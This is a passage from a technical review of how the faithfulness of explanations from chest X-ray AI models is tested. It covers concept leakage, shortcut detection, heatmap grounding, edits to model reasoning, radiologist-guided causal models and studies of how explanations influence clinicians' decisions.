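CEM and ProbCBM represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, which leaves room for other information about the image. Both lost about 18 points when they received their own answers, so training on error-free labels did not stop them from using information beyond the concepts. The standard model lost nothing, because its final stage had learned from true yes/no values. With CLIP labels, the researchers replaced the standard model with a variant that passes on graded scores, so the labels may not explain all of the difference in that row.

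Skirzyński and colleagues also used Derm7pt, a set of skin images annotated by clinicians for seven concepts. A model trained on the clinicians' concepts classified 69.0% of cases correctly, and one trained on automatic concepts classified 69.7% correctly. Correcting every concept raised the first model's accuracy to 83.8%, while the second's fell slightly to 68.8%. Correcting only two concepts per image lowered the second model's accuracy to 60.0%. This is good evidence for clinicians' labels, since the two models were about equally accurate before the corrections. The model trained on those labels responded sensibly to correct values, but the experiment doesn't show whether the concepts displayed for any one patient were the ones that mattered to the prediction.

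Average agreement with the labels can also hide errors on the concept that matters most. In the robot experiment, a simulated expert and a language model each gave the right answer for about 80% of concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement possible with perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%. The language model was no better than chance at recognising knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the results swapped too.

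### Information that leaks through a concept score

Leakage can occur even when every concept prediction matches its label. Suppose 100 patients have a mass. The concept predictor gives a score of 0.9 to the 50 patients from a cancer centre, 45 of whom have cancer, and 0.7 to the 50 from a general hospital, 15 of whom do. All 100 predictions count as correct because the scores are above 0.5. But a diagnosis predictor that receives the numerical scores can use them to infer the hospital and assign a cancer risk of 90% or 30%, while the explanation for both groups is still "mass".

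*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept has task leakage if

*I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*),

where *Ĉᵢ* is the model's representation of the concept, *Cᵢ* its true value and *Y* the diagnosis. Inter-concept leakage is extra information about the other concepts, for example a "mass" score that also depends on whether there is an effusion.

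How much leaks depends on the training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the three methods that Koh and colleagues proposed:

| Training | What the diagnosis predictor learns from | How leakage can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | It never learns to use the hidden signal, although its input may still contain one |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished concept predictor | It can learn to use any signal already in the scores |
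| Joint | Scores from a concept predictor that is still learning | The concept predictor can also learn to add useful signals |

Joint training is the obvious risk, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues also found leakage in sequential training (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). In separate training, which Rafferty and colleagues used for XpertXAI, the concept predictor is not trained to help with the diagnosis. A tree trained on 0 and 1 labels, like ClinicXAI's, will also normally treat 0.9 and 0.7 alike. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar remedy, rounding the concept predictions before the final stage receives them, but calls it ad hoc. Rounding removes the gradations, but it cannot help if the type of scanner pushes the "mass" score from 0.4 to 0.6.

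A developer who finds that a model uses a "chest drain" concept could delete it from the concept list, but *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* warns that this is not enough when the concept predictor has mixed the unwanted feature into other concepts' scores.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a practical measure of leakage. Two simple classifiers learn to predict the diagnosis, one from the true concept labels and one from the model's scores. The researchers repeat this with the first concept, the first two, and so on up to all *k*, and compute

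LEAK = (1/*kZ*) Σ max(F1 from scores − F1 from true labels, 0),

where *Z* is a scaling factor and a value near 1 means heavy leakage. If a model's scores predict the diagnosis better than the true concepts do, they must contain something extra.

Clinician-verified labels would be useful here because the measure needs true concept values. Report-derived labels could make it overestimate or underestimate leakage. If a report does not mention a visibly enlarged heart, an accurate score will predict heart failure better than the label does, and the measure will count the difference as leakage. ClinicXAI's "Mass" label includes the phrase "lung cancer", so the label itself reveals the diagnosis and could hide leakage in the score. Avoiding both problems would require concept labels from people reading the images and a diagnosis from another source, such as a biopsy.

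Leakage scores also need checking against the model's design, because a model can have low leakage without using its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated two published measures for one run of each robot model. ProbCBM had the highest task leakage, at 0.108, and ECBM the lowest, at 0.002. ECBM's leakage was low because it predicts the robot's type directly from the image until someone intervenes, so its concept scores don't affect its initial prediction.

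*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests another information-based measure of leakage in controlled synthetic experiments. The measure tracked the amount of leakage the researchers had built in, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it. They leave real datasets to future work, so their results do not show whether leakage falls as agreement with clinicians' labels rises.

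### Where the concept predictor gets its answer

Even with no leakage from the diagnosis, a concept predictor may recognise "mass" from the wrong part of the image. Training the predictor separately does not prevent this, because the concept labels record only whether a mass is present, not where it is. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues raised the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), after finding that heatmaps for bird concepts often missed the relevant part of the bird.

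Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the bird labels were part of the problem. Those labels were assigned by species, so a photograph could be labelled as showing a feature that was out of view. The researchers generated pictures of three playing cards with correct labels. Each concept was a card, such as the four of clubs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels, to see which card each concept score depended on.

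| Pictures | Concept accuracy | Where the heatmaps fell |
|---|---|---|
| Three cards drawn at random | 99.93% | Mainly on the named card |
| Poker hands, 52 concepts | 99.91% | Mainly on the named card, but less consistently |
| Poker hands, 11 concepts in fixed combinations | 99.99% | On the named card for only a few concepts |

The model whose predictions agreed best with the labels was the worst at using the right card to make them. Some cards always appeared together in its pictures, so the model could recognise one and report the others. For some hands, the heatmaps for every concept highlighted the five of clubs, so a tester who checked only that card would have thought the model had learned it properly.

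For the poker hands with 52 concepts, separate and joint training both produced heatmaps that highlighted the right cards, so the variety of concept combinations seems to have mattered more than the training method. Furby and colleagues suggest training the concept predictor on data with more varied combinations and the diagnosis predictor on other data. This is easy with cards, but radiologists cannot choose which findings occur together in a patient. XpertXAI's concepts for pleural effusion include "Effusion", "Fluid", "Costophrenic Angle" and "Meniscus Sign", which will often occur in the same patients, so a concept predictor could score well on all four by detecting only one.

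The same researchers also trained models on CheXpert, using 13 of its labels as concepts, and compared the heatmaps with outlines that two radiologists had drawn. One model used each patient's own labels, while the others used labels forced into a few common combinations. Concept accuracy was 76.8% with the patients' own labels and between 57% and 61% with the forced ones. The first model also had more of its heatmap inside the outlines for most findings, so here agreement with the labels and use of the right region did rise together.

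The researchers conclude that accurate and varied labels can teach a model to use meaningful features. The X-ray results support this only weakly, since even for the best concept, little more than 20% of the positive relevance fell inside the outlines. In one example the heatmap for consolidation was on the wrong lung, which the researchers call a reasonable error. The paper also says in one place that labels missing from CheXpert were set to 0, but in others that they were set to 1. Setting them to 1 would mark every unmentioned finding as present.

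These tests depend on heatmaps, which may be unfaithful. Removing the relevant region from the image is a more direct test. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found that models trained on full medical images still performed well with the region of interest removed, and better than with only that region visible. A model that can diagnose a disease when the diseased area is missing must be using other information in the image, even if its concepts match the report.

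### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja distrust tests that delete concepts or pixels because a deletion may leave part of a concept behind or damage another one. They also share Faber and colleagues' concern about unrealistic inputs, and cite work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on such inputs to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature. Setting "mass" to 0 on an X-ray with an obvious mass can cause a milder version of this second problem, because the remaining scores may form a combination absent from the diagnosis predictor's training data.

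Their alternative, SURF, leaves the input alone and tries to calculate the output from the explanation. For each possible answer *i*, it multiplies the strength of each concept by the importance that the explanation gives it, and adds the results:

*ŷᵢ* = Σₖ *αᵢₖcᵢₖ*.

SURF then compares these values with the model's real outputs in two ways. The first is the average difference between the raw outputs. The second converts the outputs to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a value between 0 and 1. For example, if a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and the explanation implies 60%, 10% and 30%, the probability error is 0.2.

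Kumar and Ahuja ran a sanity check on SURF and two earlier measures, which come from the explanation methods ICE and ConceptSHAP. They started with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's final layer. Then they replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should give worse scores as the explanation becomes more random. The ICE and ConceptSHAP columns show how often the rebuilt output had the same top answer as the model.

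| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure does not use the importances, so making them random could not change its score. ConceptSHAP's measure, which trains a small network to reconstruct the model's internal values, gave its best score to the fully random explanation. A second version of that measure, trained differently, gave every explanation a score of about 6%.

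This check favors SURF, because SURF's formula has the same form as the layer that supplied the perfect explanation. The check is still a fair minimum requirement, and XpertXAI's concept score would fail it, because replacing the decision tree with random rules would not change that score.

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts in a finished network. In a test on photographs of objects, the best method was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's internal values into many separate features. Its probability error was 0.195. ICE's explanations led to the model's top answer 98.9% of the time, but their error was 0.628 because they badly misrepresented how the model rated the alternatives, which matter to a doctor deciding between cancer and pneumonia.

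The study used no medical test images, and the methods found their own concepts, so it did not measure agreement with human labels. SURF also covers only the final layer, so it could not detect that a score called "mass" actually responded to the scanner.

### Planting the answer

A researcher who trains a model to depend on a planted feature knows roughly what a faithful explanation should contain. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare two ways of finding out which concepts a model uses. The researchers generated images with pairs of simple features, such as shape and colour. During training, one feature in each pair always pointed towards the right answer. The other pointed away from it, but the researchers reversed that relationship in the images used for the audit.

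An audit that only compares the model's outputs with the features present in the images identified the reversed feature's effect correctly in 18% of 60 trials. Janizek and colleagues' method finds a direction inside the network that corresponds to each concept and measures how a small step in that direction would change the output. It was correct in 92% of the trials. Both methods were almost always right about the stable feature, so mislabelled images cannot explain the audit's errors on the reversed one.

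In their chest X-ray example, a model detects pneumonia from pale areas in the lungs and ignores a marker in the corner of the image. An auditor tests it on images from a hospital where most pneumonia patients have that marker, finds that the marker and the diagnosis occur together, and wrongly concludes that the model uses the marker. Comparing explanations with report labels has the same weakness, since a finding can accompany a diagnosis without contributing to it. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that methods that test only whether a concept can be read from a network's internal values also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome.

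Janizek and colleagues' method failed for features defined by position, such as left and right, where a heatmap would do better. It also requires access to the model's internals. But it doesn't need labels from clinicians, because a separate vision-language model estimates how strongly each concept appears in each image.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added artificial confounders to real X-rays and tested which explanation methods revealed that a classifier depended on them. SHAP and Attri-Net, a model with built-in explanations, did best. In Rafferty and colleagues' comparison, SHAP often missed the boxes that radiologists drew around abnormalities. The two studies used different networks, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show that missing the radiologist's box is weak evidence against an explanation method, because a good method should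 point to a planted mark when the classifier relies on it.

*DeCoDEx* (2024) gives an especially clear example of the choice between a faithful and a clinically sensible explanation. The study added a black dot to the centre of CheXpert images, mostly those of patients with a pleural effusion. It then generated counterfactual explanations, which are edited X-rays that show what would have to change for the classifier to give another answer. An ordinary method mostly changed the dot, while DeCoDEx, which uses a detector to protect such artefacts, kept the dot and changed the signs of disease.

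A radiologist would prefer the second kind of edit, which would also agree better with clinical labels. But if the classifier relied on the dot, the first kind would be the more faithful explanation. DeCoDEx can help show what the classifier has learned about effusions, but it should not be the only method used in a safety check for shortcuts.

Real shortcuts are harder to test because nobody knows in advance what the model learned. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) studied chest drains in pneumothorax images. The basic test compares performance on patients with and without a drain, since a model that depends on the drain will miss more cases without one. This requires drain labels, which the researchers had people without medical expertise provide for a subset of CheXpert. Correct drain labels were therefore more useful for this test than a longer list of accepted signs of pneumothorax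 would have been.

### Hiding evidence from vision-language models

The crudest test of a vision-language model is to remove the image. *CheXthought* (2026) did this with cases from 300 X-rays, and every model it tested still reported findings every time. Some of these could match a patient's labels simply because those findings are common.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, measured both agreement with radiologists and dependence on the image. They asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and made heatmaps from attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input. Boxes that radiologists had drawn on PadChest images served as the human reference. They also covered each small square of the X-ray in turn with grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell, which produced a second map showing which areas affected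 the answer.

The table shows how much of each map fell inside the radiologists' boxes, and the rank correlation between the two maps. A correlation of 1 would mean that the squares were in the same order when ranked by attention as when ranked by the covering test, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Model | Attention inside the box | Effect of covering inside the box | Correlation |
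|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 8.7% | 14.8% | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, a few layers fine-tuned | 8.5% | 14.7% | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | 9.1% | 18.0% | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL | 19.8% | 3.1% | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 6.6% | 0.5% | +0.137 |

A heatmap's agreement with radiologists did not predict its faithfulness. Qwen3-VL's heatmaps had the largest share inside the radiologists' boxes, but covering those areas accounted for only 3.1% of the measured effect. MedGemma, by contrast, depended on the boxed areas more than its heatmaps indicated. LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for its heatmap to explain.

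On a second set of X-rays, which has outlines instead of boxes, fine-tuning all of MedGemma's layers raised the share of heatmaps whose peak fell inside the outline from 7.2% to 42.9%. Such an improvement can be misleading, because the same fine-tuning made the correlation with the covering test more negative on the PadChest images.

The exact correlations are uncertain because covering one square at a time can miss evidence that appears in two places, and because the researchers tested Qwen3-VL on a coarser grid than the other models. They used two ordinary X-ray classifiers to confirm that their tests could recognise good heatmaps, and the heatmaps from both matched the radiologists' outlines well. But they did not publish these classifiers' correlations with the covering test, so it is unclear how high a good heatmap would score on it. On a third collection, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlations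 were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06, but still close to zero.

How much a model depended on the right region also varied between datasets. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, by covering either the radiologist's box or a random area of the same size. Covering the box had a much larger effect on VinDr-CXR, with a difference of 0.568, but not clearly on PadChest, where the difference was 0.038 with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.100. A developer who ran the test on one hospital's images could not assume the same result at another.

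### Editing a model's reasoning

Written explanations can be tested differently, by editing them. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) asked two medical models questions about X-rays and other scans and had each write out its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and identified the answer the new version implied. The stronger form of the test put the edited text in place of the model's own reasoning and had the model continue to an answer. The weaker form put the same text in the question as evidence.

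| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes/no answers before editing | 57.2% | 80.8% |
| Answer followed the edit, shown as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answer followed the edit, placed in the model's reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Same placement, edits to whether a finding was present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Same placement, edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content. MedGemma was much more accurate, but LLaVA-Med's answers followed its reasoning more often in the stronger test and less often in the weaker one. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, and a single faithfulness percentage means little without the details of the test. The results for left and right are the most worrying for patients, because a model can write "left lung"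 in its reasoning without the word "left" having much influence on its answer. These results come from only 29 edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

Bhowal and colleagues also built steps to rate the reasoning's clinical plausibility and to check it against the image, but they left both out of this experiment, so it cannot show whether more plausible explanations were also more faithful. The experiment also tests only the step from reasoning to answer, so a model would pass if it described a mass that was not in the image and then based its answer on that mass.

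*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests whether an explanation depends on the image by editing the visual evidence that the explanation cites and asking the question again. If the new explanation still mentions an object that was removed, the model cannot have taken it from the image. The study used general vision-language models, not medical ones. The equivalent test on an X-ray would be to remove the mass that the model cited and see whether both the answer and the explanation change. A radiologist would have to confirm that the mass was gone, the rest of the chest was intact and the image still looked like a real X-ray.

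## What radiologist guidance and radiologists' ratings add

A radiologist can guide a model before training, by deciding which findings may count towards which disease, or rate its explanations afterwards. Only the guidance changes what the model computes. Rafferty and colleagues used guidance in XpertCausal, and had earlier asked a radiologist to rate explanations from XpertXAI.

### XpertCausal's matrix of diseases and findings

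XpertCausal has 11 concepts and six diagnostic labels. Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to extract both from the reports of 40,083 X-rays. A board-certified radiologist then graded the link between each concept and each label, rating 10 of the 66 links strong, 11 weak and 45 absent.

| Label | Strong links | Weak links |
|---|---|---|
| No Relevant Finding | Unremarkable | None |
| Suspicious Malignancy | Mass, Nodular Disease, Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum | Opacities, Pleural Disease |
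| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, Consolidation, Infection | Nodular Disease, Opacities, Pleural Disease |
| Pleural Effusion | Pleural Disease | Mass, Absent Lung Markings |
| Cardiac Failure | Enlarged Heart | Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum, Opacities, Pleural Disease |
| Pneumothorax | Absent Lung Markings | Pleural Disease |

Most concept bottleneck models learn to go from findings to diseases. XpertCausal starts from the opposite direction, because diseases cause findings, and uses a rule called noisy-OR that diagnostic programs already used around 1990. Each disease the patient has gets its own chance of producing the finding. The finding is absent only if every disease fails to produce it and nothing else does:

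P(*cₖ* = 1 | *y*) = 1 − (1 − *λₖ*) Π (1 − *ηⱼₖ*).

Here *y* is the set of diseases the patient has, *ηⱼₖ* is the chance that disease *j* produces concept *k*, and *λₖ* is the chance that the concept appears for some other reason. The product runs over the patient's diseases. The radiologist's matrix sets the starting value of each *η*. Training can adjust the strong and weak links, but absent links stay at zero.

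Suppose pneumonia produces opacities with probability 0.4, cardiac failure with probability 0.2, and other causes with probability 0.05. A patient with both diseases then has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.54.

To make a diagnosis, XpertCausal reverses the calculation with Bayes' rule:

P(*y* | *c*) = P(*c* | *y*) P(*y*) / Σ P(*c* | *y′*) P(*y′*),

where P(*y*) is how common a combination of diseases is in the training data, and the sum covers every possible combination. Five diseases give only 32 combinations, including the one with no disease, so a computer can work through them all.

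The next table continues the invented example with two diseases. An enlarged heart has no link to pneumonia. Cardiac failure causes an enlarged heart with probability 0.7, and other causes produce it with probability 0.05. For simplicity, both findings are certain in this example, whereas XpertCausal uses the concept predictor's probabilities.

| Patient has | Before the X-ray | After opacities | After opacities and an enlarged heart |
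|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 70% | 24% | 5% |
| Pneumonia only | 15% | 45% | 9% |
| Cardiac failure only | 12% | 20% | 55% |
| Both | 3% | 11% | 31% |

The enlarged heart lowers the total probability of pneumonia from 56% to 40%, because cardiac failure now accounts for the opacities. A concept can therefore affect a diagnosis even though the radiologist marked the link between them as absent.

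XpertCausal's explanations would not show this effect, because they display only the concepts that support the diagnosis. These are ranked by log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a finding is with the disease than without it. A doctor who saw only "Opacities" as the reason for pneumonia would not learn that the heart had counted against the diagnosis.

### What the matrix changed

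Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with a free version that uses the same formulas but learns all 66 links from the data. They also tested XpertXAI's decision tree and InceptionV3, which doesn't use concepts. The three concept models share one concept predictor, so any difference between them comes from the final stage. Calibration error is the typical gap between a predicted probability and how often the diagnosis is right.

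| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Free version | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The unconstrained causal model barely beat the decision tree on F1, so modelling diseases as causes seems to have helped little until the radiologist's matrix was added. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that causal structure needs expert constraints when the data are noisy. They may be right, but they give no confidence intervals, and the two causal models also started training from different values. XpertCausal started from the radiologist's values, while the unconstrained model started with every link equal.

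The free version could in principle have learned the same links as XpertCausal. Overfitting probably doesn't explain why it didn't, because it fitted only about 77 parameters to some 32,000 examples. Testing a third version that started from the radiologist's values but could change all of them would show whether the constraints or the starting point mattered.

The free version also learned links that make no medical sense. The largest that Rafferty and colleagues report is from pneumothorax to "Unremarkable", at 0.46. Under the noisy-OR rule, at least 46% of X-rays with a collapsed lung would be "unremarkable".

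The phrase search may have produced this odd link by marking "Unremarkable" whenever a report on a pneumothorax called the heart normal. If so, the free version learned a pattern in the labels that doesn't hold for patients. Guidance helps because the matrix stops such an error from counting in favour of pneumothorax, but the wrong labels remain in the data used to train and test the concept predictor.

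The matrix also does not affect how the concept predictor recognises a mass, so if the "Mass" score depends on the scanner, XpertCausal will still treat that score as evidence of cancer.

### What "graph faithfulness" measures

Rafferty and colleagues compare each model's links with the radiologist's matrix under the heading "Graph Faithfulness". XpertCausal's links average 0.73 where the radiologist marked them strong, 0.10 where weak and exactly 0 where absent. The free version's averages are 0.58, 0.31 and 0.09.

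Absent links stayed at zero because training could not change them. The gap between strong and weak links is also partly due to the starting values. Still, the comparison shows that training preserved the radiologist's ordering, and that the free version partly reproduced it without the radiologist's guidance.

But it measures whether the model agrees with an expert, which is different from faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, defines "plausibility" as how well a model's explanation matches one that people supply as ground truth. By that definition, "graph plausibility" would be a better name. The free version does use its link between pneumothorax and "Unremarkable", so an explanation that reported the link would be faithful but make no medical sense.

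The matrix can also raise agreement with the reports without improving the detection of any finding. In XpertCausal, only two concepts can directly support a diagnosis of pneumothorax, and five can directly support malignancy. When Rafferty and colleagues scored the explanations against report concepts, XpertCausal scored highest when the explanations listed few concepts, but the free version scored slightly higher at five. For an X-ray whose report said "hilar mass", XpertCausal gave "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum", while XpertXAI gave "Mass" and "Opacities". No radiologist has yet rated XpertCausal's explanations, and Rafferty and colleagues call doing so an important next step.

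### One radiologist and 60 X-rays

For the XpertXAI paper, Rafferty and colleagues had a radiologist with over ten years of experience score the explanations that six methods produced for each of 40 cancerous and 20 healthy X-rays. A score of 0 meant that the explanation was fully irrelevant clinically, 1 mostly irrelevant, 2 mostly relevant and 3 fully relevant.

| Method | Cancerous X-rays | Healthy X-rays |
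|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM | Mostly 0 | Mostly 0 |
| CXR-LLaVA | Often low | Fairly good |
| XCBs | Often 2 or 3 | Lower, with false signs of disease |
| XpertXAI | Mostly 3 | All 3 |

The radiologist's only criticism of XpertXAI was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. The gap between XpertXAI and the heatmaps is so large that another radiologist would probably also have preferred XpertXAI. The smaller differences between XpertXAI and XCBs on cancerous X-rays are less likely to hold with another radiologist.

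XpertXAI's perfect score on healthy X-rays is puzzling. Only one of the two concepts it displays can fit a healthy chest, so the other must have been a sign of disease, unless the system hides concepts with low scores. If the system did show a sign of disease, the radiologist presumably ignored it, even though false signs of disease lowered XCBs' ratings on the same X-rays.

The paper does not report whether the rater had also chosen XpertXAI's concepts, but its reference to "the consultant radiologist in our study" suggests that there was only one radiologist. A rater who had chosen the concepts would naturally find them relevant. The paper also does not describe any blinding, which would have been difficult because coloured patches are easy to tell apart from pairs of medical terms.

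*CheXthought* had a stronger design for rating written reasoning. For 300 X-rays, it compared reasoning dictated by radiologists with reasoning generated by three AI models. Three senior radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, and the order of the texts varied from case to case. The dictated reasoning averaged 4.81, and the models' averages ranged from 3.89 to 4.14.

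Even this design did not measure faithfulness. One of its four scales, "causal support", is close, but it measures whether the findings in the text justify the text's conclusions. A model could base its diagnosis on a chest drain, write a sound argument for it from the lung markings, and still receive full marks.

### What a low rating for a heatmap means

The XpertXAI rater noted that heatmaps often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. This does not show that the heatmap method failed, and neither does a heatmap that misses a radiologist's box.

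In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines on CheXpert images. They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to tell from a badly placed heatmap whether the heatmap method, the network or both failed. In their "nightmare scenario", developers reject a sound network because of a bad heatmap.

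Their network detected medical devices very accurately, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline only 36% of the time. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 66% worse than that of a separate group of radiologists who marked the same X-rays.

Radiologists' outlines also differ from one another. Saporta and colleagues measured the overlap between two outlines as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The highest average for any finding was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. For atelectasis and consolidation, Grad-CAM overlapped better with the reference outlines than the second group of radiologists did. An explanation can therefore score badly against one expert's outline of a blurred finding because experts draw its edges differently.

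### Whether one expert is enough

A single radiologist also designed XpertCausal's concepts and matrix. Rafferty and colleagues defend using one radiologist much as they did for XpertXAI, and add that one radiologist normally reports each X-ray.

The defence is reasonable for the vocabulary but weaker for judgements about individual images. Hospitals use one reader partly because they cannot afford several, and the practice does not show that a second reader would agree. *CheXthought* measured agreement on 22,712 X-rays that at least two of its 501 radiologists and trainees had read independently.

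| Finding | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 |
| No finding | 0.71 |
| Lung lesion | 0.60 |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 |

One expert might be enough to judge whether "Effusion" is correct, but the XpertXAI ratings concerned lung cancer, and kappa for the relevant finding is only 0.60. Senior radiologists agreed somewhat more (overall kappa 0.79) than second-year residents (0.68). The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague definitions, which suggests that written definitions would help as much as additional readers.

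Other studies in which radiologists checked AI output found similar agreement. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists judged labels that a language model had proposed for X-rays. Kappa between an individual radiologist and the majority was 0.622, though the majority seems to have included that radiologist's own vote.

Judging whether evidence supports a finding is also harder than reading a report. In a study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, two radiologists agreed on 97.7% of report findings. They also judged 328 pairs of a finding and a sentence offered as evidence for it. Language models agreed with each radiologist on only about 70% to 74% of these pairs, roughly as often as the radiologists agreed with each other. Rating an explanation is more like this task than like reading a report.

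None of these studies asked several radiologists to fill in the same matrix of concepts and diseases. The matrix has 66 cells, so filling it in would be quick, and Rafferty and colleagues could retrain XpertCausal with each radiologist's version to see whether the differences affect its diagnoses.

### Convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses

Explanations with correct concepts can make doctors' decisions worse. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Fool Me Once?*, where 85 doctors and medical students each judged AI suggestions on 80 chest X-rays. The suggestions were right 70% of the time and came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. The participants believed that they were using four different systems, but all four used the same classifier.

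The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from MIMIC-CXR reports, so they sounded like a radiologist's writing. That model wrote each sentence after the classifier had chosen its answer, so the answer could not have depended on the sentence.

Three radiologists rated the correctness of each explanation separately from that of the suggestion. When they thought a suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to findings relevant to that suggestion. An explanation could therefore get a high rating for describing a real opacity in support of a pneumonia that the patient did not have. The same explanation would also score well against concept labels from the patient's report.

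These explanations were the most harmful. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was relatively correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Across all wrong suggestions, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap. Some of the study's effects were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

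Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. If Kayser and colleagues had asked only for ratings, they would have recommended written explanations, which made people most likely to accept a wrong answer.

Correct explanations did help when the AI was right. In cases where explanations were good for right answers and poor for wrong ones, text and a heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. A poor explanation of a wrong diagnosis helps a doctor notice the error, and training a model to cite only correct findings could remove that warning.

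*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found a similar gap between ratings and decisions among 33 physicians, only about four of whom worked in radiology. The physicians preferred a box around the abnormality combined with a written report, and rated this format 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. With it, 32% of their diagnoses were still wrong and another 20% partly wrong. Half of the AI diagnoses in the survey were deliberately false, so these rates would be lower with a good model.

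One of the survey's sample explanations offers a report in support of atelectasis, but the report describes a small pneumothorax and never mentions atelectasis. Physicians who rate this format highly probably do so because it is familiar.

The type of explanation can also change physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI without their noticing, as *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found. Of the study's 220 participants, 132 were radiologists, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, so expertise in reading images does not remove the problem.

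The format of a written explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues that compared ways for a language model to present its advice to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar clinical format, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

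Explanations can improve radiologists' performance. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists searched 50 CheXpert images for lung lesions and did better when a heatmap accompanied the AI's score. Lesions are small and easy to overlook, so a heatmap that directs attention to the right place can help regardless of how the network reached its score. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast imaging, every form of AI support beat no support, but two of the four forms lowered accuracy by about 7 points compared with the simplest. Whether an explanation helps a doctor matters, but neither helpfulness nor faithfulness guarantees the other.

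### Asking radiologists to predict the model

A radiologist's judgement can help test faithfulness if it is checked against the model's output. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the closest measure of full transparency may be how well people can predict a model's output on new cases. They also cite an experiment in which people's preferences among explanations did not match their ability to make such predictions. They consider this prediction test of limited use in radiology because the predictions are so nuanced.

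This test would be easier with a concept bottleneck model, which has a short list of concepts that a tester can change. A radiologist would see the X-ray, the diagnosis and the explanation "Mass", and predict the model's output if the "mass" score were set to 0. The tester would then make the change and run the model.

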